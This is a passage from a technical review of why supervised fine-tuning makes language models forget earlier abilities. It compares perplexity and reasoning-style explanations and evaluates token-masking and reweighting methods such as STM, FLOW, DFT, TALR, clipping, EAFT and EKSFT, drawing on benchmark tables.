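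Researchers disagree on how well such drift predicts forgetting. In the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, changes in activations predicted forgetting no better than changes in weights did. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that representational drift after the first pass through the data helped identify runs that would keep their older abilities, while weight change was a poor guide. Among runs with nearly the best accuracy on a dataset of textures, the one selected by weight change retained 23.0% of its earlier performance, while another retained 86.2%. The two studies measure drift differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

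### Size and direction

The size of an update matters more when its direction stays the same. The CLIP experiments shrank an update without changing its direction by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones, and this restored lost abilities. Two updates from different datasets usually point in different directions, so the smaller one can easily do more harm, as happened with Gemma.

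At each training step of their small network, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the change in the weights with the direction that would raise the loss on the clothing images fastest. Steps that changed the outputs on the digits more also tended to point more in that direction. This may be why KL predicted forgetting so well in that network, but this pattern needn't hold for every pair of tasks.

The abilities that fine-tuning damages can indicate the direction in which it changed the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared how much each model's abilities declined after fine-tuning on documents with how much they had improved earlier, in the training that turned a pretrained model into an assistant. The correlation was about 0.9. Instruction-following, mathematics and coding had improved most and then declined most, while skills that had barely improved hardly declined. Fine-tuning seems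 to have moved the models back towards their pretrained behaviour.

The same weight update can reduce a model's abilities in some contexts but not others. In an experiment from *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a fine-tuned model reasoned worse than it had before fine-tuning when its prompt contained one label, but as well as before when the prompt contained a different label.

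## Can high-perplexity data be harmless?

Some high-perplexity data does little harm. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (LessWrong, May 2026), Prasanna, Xu and colleagues found that models trained on lists of numbers lost much less ability than models trained on ordinary chat answers, even though the numbers had higher perplexity. They argue that the damage comes from a change in how a model reasons. The number-list result is the strongest evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but it doesn't rule perplexity out, because training on surprising tokens may cause that change in reasoning.

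### Training on another model's answers

In each experiment, a teacher model answered prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general requests to a chatbot, and a student model then trained on those answers with LoRA. The students included Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen models of 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, so several were much larger than the models in most studies of forgetting. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

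Prasanna and colleagues tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and a set of Olympiad problems. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. On MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, the losses ranged from small to large, depending on the pair. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference.

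An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a competition problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning. The training therefore seems to have damaged extended reasoning more than knowledge, although a small loss of reliability at every step would produce the same pattern. Suppose training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The chance of solving a 5-step problem then falls from 95% to 86%, while the chance of solving a 40-step problem falls from 67% to 30%.

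### Perplexity across pairs of models

Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the perplexity of a teacher model's answers, as measured by the student model, and how much the student's abilities declined after fine-tuning on them. If high perplexity were the main cause of the decline, the correlation should be stronger.

A weak correlation across a limited set of pairs does not rule out a real effect. With 30 independent pairs, for instance, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.6. These pairs are not independent, because the same models appear in many of them. The losses are also noisy, because a score near 50% on 200 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points. Students also differ in how easily their reasoning breaks down, which would obscure any trend within a single student. Wu and colleagues found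 a trend when they trained one student, Llama 3 8B, on answers from several sources.

The teacher's ability doesn't explain the damage well. Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. Prasanna and colleagues fitted a line relating the damage to the performance gap between student and teacher. The line predicts substantial damage when the teacher is only as good as the student, and no damage only when the teacher is ahead by 13 percentage points. This relationship depends heavily on the Llama models, which were weak at mathematics and also tended to harm their students. Without them, the correlation between the performance gap and the damage drops to 0.389.

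*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) gives another example of a strong teacher producing a weak student. Students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on the CL-bench benchmark. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the lowest-scoring student. That student's reasoning was about as long as Kimi-K3's but much less successful.

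### Lists of numbers

Prasanna and colleagues tested this more directly with the lists of three-digit numbers mentioned earlier, which contain no prose to imitate. They generated the lists by giving Llama 3.1 8B three numbers and asking it to continue the sequence with up to ten more and no explanation. They then trained some student models on all the outputs and others on only those that followed these rules. The number lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage.

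This rules out the simplest form of the perplexity explanation, that any high-perplexity text causes forgetting. But the large gradients from random numbers should mostly cancel out, as explained earlier.

Llama's numbers were probably not perfectly random, but they can't have followed a pattern as consistent as a writing style. The experiment therefore leaves open whether surprising tokens do harm when they keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Measuring the weight updates would show whether the numbers left the weights almost unchanged or changed them harmlessly.

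The two datasets also differ in answer length and prompts. A list of ten numbers probably contains fewer training tokens than a chat answer. A model can also easily learn to give a special kind of answer when asked to continue a list of numbers.

In another experiment, student models answered the Alpaca prompts in prose under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then trained on those answers with the instruction removed. This did little or no damage except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. Without the instruction, the model should give the first pirate words low probability. Later ones should be easier to predict, because an opening like "Arr, matey" indicates the style of the rest. The average perplexity may therefore have been modest. Still, the result shows that a model's style can change greatly while its reasoning stays intact.

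### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Prasanna and colleagues conclude that training a model on another model's answers pushes it into an unfamiliar reasoning style. By reasoning style they mean the phrases and notation a model usually uses to work through a problem, the order of its steps and the checks it makes. Qwen models, for example, normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but stopped after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier reinforcement learning had taught Qwen to solve problems in its own style, so it might well do worse in Llama's.

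Their best evidence is that lost performance usually came back quickly. They took students damaged by training on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and briefly trained them on chat answers that the same students had written before the damage. These answers were unrelated to the test problems, so they can't have retaught competition mathematics, and the ability must have survived in the weights.

Recovery wasn't always complete. In full-weight training, Qwen regained all its performance but Llama 3.3 70B did not. Some loss also remained when the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model could try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times, though the gap between the damaged and original versions narrowed.

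Giving a damaged Qwen model the first part of an answer written by the original Qwen also helped. Its performance improved much faster than that of Llama models given the same openings. If the openings had helped only by supplying part of the answer, the Llama models should have improved as much.

In the experiment with labelled prompts mentioned earlier, half of the training examples were labelled "mode A" and the other half "mode B". The student apparently trained on its own answers under A and on the teacher's under B. The damage appeared only in mode B, so the surprising text had changed the weights without destroying the model's ability to reason. This is strong evidence that such text doesn't simply overwrite other abilities, although the mode A examples may have helped to protect them. With full-weight training, the damage to the Qwen students again appeared only in mode B, but Llama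 3.3 70B got worse in both modes.

Two further experiments are less decisive. Some Qwen3 models can either write out their reasoning before answering or skip it. Prasanna and colleagues trained two of them on teacher answers with the reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests, and the models kept most of their ability. This fits the style explanation, because the models were never trained directly on reasoning text. But they were therefore never trained on any surprising tokens in that text either, so the experiments don't rule out perplexity as the cause of damage.

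The last experiment placed ten of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt during training and removed them for the tests. This reduced the damage in the largest Qwen model and in DeepSeek-V3.1, but did less for Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest Qwen. Using ten answers from a Qwen model instead gave no protection. Prasanna and colleagues reason that the student learned the teacher's style as a response to the prompt, and so didn't adopt it in general. But ten examples of a teacher's writing also make its next answer easier to predict, so they probably lowered the perplexity of the training text. The perplexity explanation therefore predicts the same result.

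The two explanations are partly about different things, since perplexity is meant to explain which tokens cause the damage, while reasoning style is meant to explain what the damage consists of. Both can be right if the tokens to which the student model assigns the lowest probability are the ones where the teacher's reasoning style differs from its own.

### Masking and rewriting another model's answers

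In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used masking to test this possibility on Qwen3-32B. They trained the model on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus, including the reasoning, and evaluated it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% |
| Claude's answers, LoRA | 48.0% |
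| Claude's answers with the 5% most surprising tokens masked, LoRA | 63.3% |
| Qwen's own answers | 60.6% |
| Claude's answers, full weights | 50.5% |
| Claude's answers with the 5% most surprising tokens masked, full weights | 56.6% |

Masking 5% of tokens prevented about 70% of the loss with LoRA and about a third with full-weight training. With LoRA, training on the masked answers did slightly less harm than training on Qwen's own, though the difference is only about five questions. These results support the perplexity explanation on a larger model and a harder test than Wu and colleagues used. They don't show whether the masked tokens did harm because they were surprising or because they carried Claude's style. A run that masked 5% of tokens at random would make the comparison stronger.

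Some of the lost accuracy came from responses with no final answer. In the full-weight run without masking, the scoring program found an answer in about 71% of responses, compared with 98% for the original model. Allowing longer responses didn't help. The trained model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish.

In a separate experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that perplexity did predict the damage to a single student. They had several models rewrite GPT-4.1's answers, then trained the student, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version. They did this for two sets of prompts and averaged each score over three runs.

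| Model that rewrote the answers | GPQA accuracy, first set | GPQA accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (the student) | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |

The student scored 57.1% to 60.4% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 72.7% to 74.2% for the original model. The more improbable a version was under the student model, the lower the student scored after training on it. Rewrites by the larger Qwen model did no more harm than the student's own, so text from another model can be fairly safe. But models from one family probably reason in similar ways as well as assigning high probability to each other's text, and de la Fuente and Conmy caution that they couldn't separate the effect of a teacher's identity from that of its distance to the student.

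Another of their results fits neither explanation well. In one of the two settings, training hurt the students' performance on 400 MATH problems by about the same amount whether GPT-4.1 or the student had done the rewriting. A harmful change of reasoning style should have shown up in this comparison.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to change the style of a teacher model's answers while keeping the ideas. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Qwen's score on OJBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. They then made a second set in which the two models took turns, with Qwen writing connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see" and GPT-OSS writing the solution steps. After training on this set, Qwen scored 25.4%, even though GPT-OSS had written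 up to 78% of the tokens.

The two sets differed in more than style. Within the same length limit, the jointly written solutions were correct more often than GPT-OSS's own, by 11 points on OJBench. Qwen's phrases may have led GPT-OSS to finish its reasoning sooner. Most of the damage was also to programming, the target task. On GPQA, a non-target test, Qwen's score fell from 60.2% to 55.8% after training on GPT-OSS's answers and to 59.3% after training on the joint ones.

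Training on text in the student's own style didn't always preserve its abilities. Huang, Yang and colleagues also had Qwen write complete solutions after seeing a reference answer from GPT-OSS. Training on these solutions lowered Qwen's OJBench score to 14.2% and its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 69.2% to 62.3%. Seeing the answer may have led Qwen to write reasoning that skipped the work of finding it.

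### Rereading the Python results

The reasoning-style explanation also suggests another reading of Wu and colleagues' results. The average drop in accuracy after ordinary training on MBPP's bare Python answers hides large differences between benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training.

| Benchmark | What the prompt asks for | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after | Gemma 2 2B: before | Gemma 2 2B: after |
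|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reasoning, then a number after four hash signs | 72.6 | 18.5 | 58.5 | 19.3 |
| MATH | reasoning, then a last line starting "Answer:" | 31.4 | 23.3 | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| ARC | a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 78.2 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| BIRD | a database query and nothing else | 20.5 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| IFEval | varies with the instruction | 73.7 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 60.2 |

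GSM8K accounts for more than half of Llama's average loss of 34.7%. The average loss on the other three non-target tasks is 21.5%. Neither average includes IFEval.

After training, Llama solved a larger share of the competition problems in MATH than of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Before training, its GSM8K score had been more than twice its MATH score. A loss of arithmetic ability should lower both scores, and it is hard to see why it would lower the score on the easier test so much more. A change in how Llama answers could explain the difference. Training on bare code may have taught it to skip its working, as suggested earlier, or Llama may have left out the hash signs that the scoring program looks for, in which case it would only appear worse.

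This is an inference from the scores, and the IFEval result is evidence against part of it. Llama lost only 4.9 points on IFEval, where many of the instructions are about format. A model that still follows most such instructions should usually write the four-hash marker. Skipped working therefore seems a better explanation than a missing marker for most of the GSM8K loss, but we would have to read the model's answers to be sure.

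Mistral 7B's results suggest more clearly that GSM8K scores can depend on the form of the answers. Its score rose from 31.7% to 36.9% after ordinary training on the Python problems, and to 49.1% with STM. A few hundred short programs can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so it probably began to reason more fully or to put its answers where the scoring program could find them. The paper's tables conflict for Llama trained on MATH. One lists 48.6% for ARC and 67.9% for GSM8K, and another swaps the two figures, so we can't tell from that run which score fell more.

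If the damage comes from a change in answer style, STM would help by masking the tokens that teach the new style. A chat model asked for a Python function usually begins with a sentence such as "Here is a function that…", so it is likely to assign a low probability to a reference answer's first token if that token is "def", the Python keyword that starts a function. Most of what follows is ordinary code. STM would mask "def" and keep much of the rest, so the model would train on Python code without learning to leave out its usual introduction and explanation, and its answer style on other tasks would stay the same.

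This would explain why random masking didn't help Llama, since masking a random quarter of the tokens leaves the opening token in about three quarters of the answers. It doesn't explain why random masking helped Gemma. It does suggest that the surprising tokens in Python answers differ from those in number lists. Before "def", the model is probably confident that a different word comes next, while before a random number it has no strong expectation, so entropy would be lower before "def".

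## Which surprising tokens should count for less?

Selective Token Masking (STM) gives each token a weight of 1 or 0, so the model never trains directly on tokens with a weight of 0. Other methods keep all the tokens but reduce the influence of surprising ones. Most of these methods use only a token's probability, so they don't distinguish a token the model was unsure about from one that contradicts a confident prediction. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) does, and in its developers' tests it prevented more forgetting than the probability-based methods. The reason is less clear, because the developers' explanation that tokens contradicting confident predictions produce very large gradients doesn't fit the arithmetic, and another method gets good results by leaving out the tokens that EAFT keeps.

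### Weighting whole examples

The simplest of these methods, FLOW, gives each training example a single weight. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, calculate it from the example's loss under the original model:

weight = exp(−loss / median loss)

FLOW gives an example with the median loss a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median loss a weight of 0.14. If the loss is an average over tokens, the weight is the example's perplexity raised to the power −1/(median loss), so FLOW directly downweights high-perplexity examples.

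The formula comes from a compromise between two aims. The weights should favour examples with low loss, but they shouldn't all go to a few examples. Sanyal and colleagues therefore minimise

Σ (weight × loss) + τ Σ (weight × log weight)

with weights that sum to 1. The second sum is smallest when the weights are equal, and the constant τ sets its importance. Setting the derivatives to zero gives weights proportional to exp(−loss/τ), and FLOW uses the median loss as τ.

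When Sanyal and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems, FLOW preserved 5.4% more accuracy on general tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, but scored 0.8% lower on GSM8K. The effect was much larger in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning on new image collections cut its accuracy on the original collection from 69.8% to 19.6%, while FLOW kept it at 65.2%. Accuracy on the new images was 83.9% with FLOW and 89.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

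A single weight per example is imprecise when only one word is surprising. Suppose the median loss is 0.78, the loss of the lunch sentence that ends in "hot". That sentence has a weight of 0.37, but the version ending in "geological" has a weight of 0.06. Changing the fifth word makes the other four count for about a sixth as much as they do in the "hot" version.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

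Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies the loss of each token by the token's current probability:

token loss = −w log p, with w = p

DFT treats w as a constant when computing the gradient, so its gradient is p times the ordinary one. The ordinary score gradient has a length between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p), so DFT's has a length between p(1 − p) and √2 × p(1 − p). Both bounds are largest at a probability of 0.5 and shrink towards zero on either side.

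Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), from Lin and colleagues, uses a similar weight:

w = p^(1/τ), but never less than a fixed minimum

TALR's weighting comes from the same compromise as FLOW, applied to tokens. To set τ, TALR averages the token loss within each example, then takes the median across the current batch. With τ = 1, it gives the same weights as DFT, except that TALR also sets a minimum weight. With τ = 0.5, it squares the token's probability. The table's values leave out the minimum and are for the case where one other token has all the remaining probability.

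| Probability of the right token | Gradient length, SFT | Gradient length, DFT | Gradient length, TALR with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| 0.1 | 1.273 | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 1.400 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

Under DFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 has no more influence than one with a probability of 0.99. Wu, Zhou and colleagues present DFT as a correction to SFT, but it is better understood as a change of objective. Its gradient is the gradient of −p, so it raises the sum of the right tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 improves SFT's objective as much as raising it from 0.01 to 1, but it barely improves DFT's. The case for calling DFT a correction rests on rewriting the SFT gradient with a factor of 1/p, as *InfoSFT*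 also does. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this factor makes the gradients of improbable tokens excessively large, but it cancels out, as explained earlier.

DFT produced higher mathematics scores than SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, it averaged 37.2% with DFT and 23.6% with SFT. Llama 3.2 3B, which is not specialised in mathematics, averaged only 4.7% with DFT and 3.2% with SFT. These are gains on the target task, so they don't show whether DFT prevents forgetting.

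Lin and colleagues did measure forgetting. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to calculate clinical scores from patient notes, then tested them on instruction-following, arithmetic and programming. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the average general score was 38.1% after SFT, 45.0% after FLOW and 50.2% after TALR. Accuracy on the clinical task was 55.8%, 55.3% and 54.2%, respectively. At a fifth of that learning rate, all three methods did much less damage. TALR's general score was then 2.5 points higher than SFT's, but its clinical score was 3.3 points lower.

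*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, using DFT and a KL penalty. The developers added the penalty because models trained with DFT alone tend to drift from their original predictions.

### Clipping each token's update

Token-wise clipping limits how quickly a token can become more likely. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* reported that clipping reduced forgetting outside the training domain by 11.54% and improved performance by 7.09% after a later round of reinforcement learning.

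Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give an explicit formula for this kind of clipping. Training maximises, for each token,

min(r, 1 + ε), where r = current probability / reference probability

The reference is a recent copy of the model, and ε is 0.28 in the main experiments. The gradient is r times the ordinary one until the token's probability is 28% above the reference's, and zero after that. Training can raise the probability further only after the program updates the reference.

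A token with a reference probability above 0.78 can't reach the limit, because a 28% rise would take it past 1. A token that starts at 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.00128, and if it stops at the limit each time, it needs 26 updates of the reference to pass 0.5. Clipping therefore mainly slows the learning of improbable tokens. It doesn't reduce their gradients at the start, since r is 1 just after each update. If the program updated the reference before every step, clipping would have no effect.

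Zhu and colleagues trained two chat models on long mathematical solutions. For the last column of the table, they used ordinary SFT first and then switched to clipping. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Original | SFT | Clipping | SFT, then clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 73.9 | 54.4 | 73.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other benchmarks | 57.5 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 59.1 |
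| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 78.1 | 33.5 | 69.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, six other benchmarks | 48.5 | 53.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

Nearly all the forgetting was on IFEval, and clipping prevented most of it. Clipping did not help when it started after a period of ordinary SFT. The damage apparently happens early in training, when the new text is most surprising, and clipping doesn't undo it.

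### Fixed and changing weights

STM and FLOW use the original model's predictions and never revise them. The other methods recalculate their weights as the model learns.

| Method | Weight | When the program calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| STM | 1 for a token with a perplexity up to 2.5, otherwise 0 | once, before training |
| FLOW | exp(−loss / median loss) for a whole example | once, before training |
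| DFT | p | at every step |
| TALR | p^(1/τ), with a minimum | at every step, including τ |
| Clipping | r, or 0 once r exceeds 1 + ε | at every step, against a reference that changes less often |
| EAFT | entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens / log 20 | at every step |

If token weights change during training, a token can start to count once it becomes easier to predict. Lin and colleagues tested this by training a model only on tokens to which it currently assigned a probability above 0.2. A larger share of tokens exceeded that threshold in the second pass through the data than in the first, so training on the easier tokens had made some of the harder ones more likely.

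However, an improbable token can get so little weight that it stays improbable. Suppose a token has one rival and starts with a probability of 0.001, and plain gradient descent acts directly on the two tokens' scores. Raising the probability to 0.5 then takes about 130 times as many steps with DFT as with SFT. Real training updates shared parameters, so training on other tokens can also raise this token's probability, but the effect may be small for a rare name or an unfamiliar fact. TALR reduces this problem by setting a minimum weight.

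### Confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues developed EAFT after plotting training tokens by probability and entropy. In text that a model had written itself, tokens either had high probability or came at points where the model was unsure. The fine-tuning data also had a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, the confident conflicts.

A model's own text contains few surprising tokens at low-entropy positions because, when a model samples from its own predictions, the average token loss at any position equals the entropy there. At a position with an entropy of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.05 comes up only one time in twenty, but a dataset written by someone else can contain that token every time.

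Diao and colleagues also found that the high-entropy region contained many abstract verbs and connecting words, such as "depends", which appear where a line of reasoning can go in several directions. Confident conflicts were mostly specific names, rare technical terms and errors in the data.

In their pilot experiment, they masked the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and this nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. They conclude that these conflicts are the main cause of forgetting, but a firmer conclusion would need a comparison run that masked the same number of surprising tokens with high entropy.

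EAFT replaces the mask with a gradual weight:

token loss = −w log p, with w = (entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens) / log 20

The weight ranges from 0, when the model is certain of one token, to 1, when the 20 most likely tokens have equal probability. Using only 20 tokens saves memory, and the result correlates at 0.999 with the entropy over the whole vocabulary.

The two models described at the beginning, which both gave the right token a probability of 0.05, show the difference between DFT and EAFT.

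| Where the other 95% is | Entropy | Gradient length, SFT | Gradient length, DFT | Gradient length, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival token | 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 19 tokens with 5% each | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

DFT nearly removes both tokens from training, while EAFT removes only the one that contradicts a confident prediction. The EAFT weight doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it also reduces the gradients of tokens the model predicts confidently and correctly. This matters less because those gradients are already small.

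### How the methods compare

Diao and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. In the table, "maths" is the average score on GSM8K and two AIME competitions, and "general" is the change in points on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to. These changes are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because a few of the paper's printed averages don't match them. The KL row is SFT with a KL penalty.

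| Training | Qwen3-4B: maths | Qwen3-4B: general | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | Qwen2.5-32B: general | GLM4-9B: maths | GLM4-9B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | – | 43.8 | – | 34.5 | – |
| SFT | 69.4 | −4.3 | 66.5 | −3.1 | 40.1 | −5.9 |
| KL | 69.0 | −1.5 | 53.6 | −3.9 | 36.7 | −6.0 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | −2.0 | 65.4 | −2.3 | 40.4 | −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | −4.0 | 36.4 | −8.4 |
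| TALR | 64.4 | −4.8 | 59.5 | −4.9 | 40.0 | −5.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | −1.0 | 65.5 | −1.0 | 39.4 | −3.9 |

EAFT caused the least forgetting on all three models and stayed within about a point of SFT in mathematics. FLOW was the only other method that caused less forgetting than SFT on every model. TALR caused slightly more forgetting than SFT on Qwen3-4B, and DFT caused considerably more on GLM4-9B, where the whole difference came from MMLU.

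The general averages depend heavily on single benchmarks. Most of the drop in Qwen3-4B's general average after SFT came from CLUEWSC, which fell by 10.7 points, while MMLU and IFEval fell by 0.6 and 1.5. The maths averages are also imprecise because each AIME has only 30 problems, although Diao and colleagues averaged three runs.

The TALR and FLOW rows need particular caution because the paper's appendix misdescribes both methods. It describes TALR as concentrating on hard tokens, but Lin and colleagues' formula does the opposite. It also describes FLOW's weights as changing with the losses during training, when they are fixed beforehand. If the experiments followed these descriptions, they didn't test TALR and FLOW as originally defined.

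EAFT also reduced forgetting with other kinds of training data. After training on medical reasoning, a version of Qwen3-4B lost 4.8 points on the general tests with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT, while its medical scores were almost the same with either method. After training on tool use, the losses were 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT, but the tool-use score rose by only 0.3 points with EAFT, compared with 0.9 with SFT.

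In other experiments, probability was a better guide to which tokens should count for less. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mask tokens whose current probability is below a threshold. When another model sorted the tokens of reference answers into essential reasoning and replaceable wording, the improbable tokens were mostly replaceable wording. After training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks fell by 1.8 points with SFT and 1.5 with DFT, but rose by 0.2 with the mask. Even with the mask, its IFEval score fell from 69.3% to 63.8%.

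### Is the gradient larger when the model is confident?

Diao and colleagues attribute EAFT's success to gradient size. They argue that a confident conflict produces a very large gradient that overwrites what the model has learned, while a token for which the model's prediction is uncertain produces a smaller one.

The score gradients for two tokens with the same probability differ in length by a factor of at most √2. In the example above, the lengths are 1.34 and 0.97. A difference this small is unlikely to distinguish harmful tokens from harmless ones, especially since Adam largely cancels differences in overall gradient size. The effects on the earlier weights could differ more, but that would have to be measured.

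Training also requires the same total change at that position whether the model favored one wrong token or spread its probability over many. Suppose training raises the right token's probability from 0.05 to 0.9 and the other tokens shrink in proportion. The right token's score has to rise by 5.1 relative to every other token's, whether one token held the remaining 0.95 or 19 tokens held 0.05 each. The KL divergence from the original prediction is 2.0 in both cases.

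When a model strongly predicts one token and is trained on another, it loses the answer it would nearly always have given, and benchmark scores may fall if that answer was useful elsewhere. A model that was undecided between twenty tokens had no settled answer to lose. A confident prediction may also rest on associations that the model uses in many other contexts, so reversing it would also affect its predictions there. This would explain why such conflicts do more harm without requiring larger gradients, but the experiments don't test this directly.

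The DFT results are hard to explain by conflicts alone. DFT gives every token with a probability below about 0.12 a smaller weight than EAFT does, however confident the model is. It therefore suppresses the most improbable conflicts more strongly, yet it caused more forgetting than EAFT on all three models. Some of EAFT's advantage must come from how it treats the other tokens. DFT may put too much of the training into tokens that are already fairly likely, which would make the model's existing preferences more extreme. This would fit the drift that the developers of Palmyra x6 guard against with their KL penalty.

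### Masking the tokens that EAFT keeps

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, make nearly the opposite choice. At each step, their method, EKSFT, masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. It also masks the 20% where the model's prediction has moved furthest from that of the original model, as measured by KL. The two groups overlap, so together they cover roughly 27% of the tokens. At the masked positions, two extra terms in the loss keep the entropy high and the KL low:

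loss = token loss on the unmasked tokens − 0.05 × entropy + 0.05 × KL

They also justify their choice by the size of the gradient, which they say is much larger when the model is unsure than when it is confident and right. Diao and colleagues instead compare being unsure with being confident and wrong. Both comparisons can be correct, because the squared gradient length is up to 2 for a confident mistake, about 1 for a very uncertain prediction and close to 0 for a confident correct one. Gradient size therefore doesn't determine which tokens to leave out.

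The different aims of the two methods explain more of the disagreement. EKSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model must try varied solutions to find good ones. High-entropy tokens are often where one solution branches off from another, and imitating a single reference answer teaches the model to take the same branch each time. Liu, Sun and colleagues used only 3,000 examples for fine-tuning and left another 43,000 for reinforcement learning. EAFT is for ordinary fine-tuning, where the model can learn which branch to take only from the examples.

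The results fit this aim. On Qwen3-4B, the average score on four mathematics competitions was 41.0% with SFT and 41.7% with EKSFT. The difference was larger in the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which was 63.3% with SFT and 68.4% with EKSFT. After reinforcement learning, the average scores were 45.8% with SFT and 47.4% with EKSFT. The tests covered mathematics and tool use, so they don't measure how much the model forgot.

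The masking itself may not explain EKSFT's gains. Without the two extra terms, EKSFT averaged 39.4% on Qwen3-4B, worse than SFT, but 41.3% on Qwen3-8B, where SFT averaged 39.1%. The KL criterion may also remove some of the tokens that EAFT suppresses. A confident conflict has low entropy at first, but once training starts to reverse the model's prediction, the token's KL rises and EKSFT can mask it.

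Liu, Wu and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on high-entropy tokens. They trained models on 2,000 general instruction examples, in one condition using only the high-entropy tokens. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 82.5% of GSM8K before training, 55.4% after SFT, 46.5% after training on the high-entropy tokens alone, and 87.8% after DFT. The same selection made little difference to the GSM8K scores of four other models. It is also harsher than EAFT, which keeps some weight on all but the most certain predictions.

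Other researchers give confident conflicts more weight in training. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, RANK-TUNER, which treats tokens with low probability and low entropy as the most important ones to learn. This is reasonable when the model is confidently wrong. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts because it would suppress the corrections.

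### Could entropy explain the random numbers?

Prasanna, Xu and colleagues found that training on lists of random numbers did little harm. This is expected if confident conflicts cause forgetting, because training on them overturns no confident prediction. But this explanation is an untested inference, since their experiment compared perplexity with damage and didn't measure entropy at each number.

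The cancellation of gradients, discussed earlier, predicts the same result, and the two explanations are closely related. Over many similar positions, the average score gradient is

predicted probabilities − actual frequencies

For random numbers, the average gradient has a length close to zero. But if a model gives 20 tokens 5% each and the data always contains the same one of them, the gradients don't cancel and their average has a length of 0.97. If the model gives one token 95% and another 5%, and the data always contains the second, the length is 1.34. Gradients from confident conflicts that keep recurring can't cancel, while those from high-entropy tokens may or may not. Low entropy could therefore be a sign of gradients that add up, which would explain EAFT's results better than the lengths of individual gradients do.

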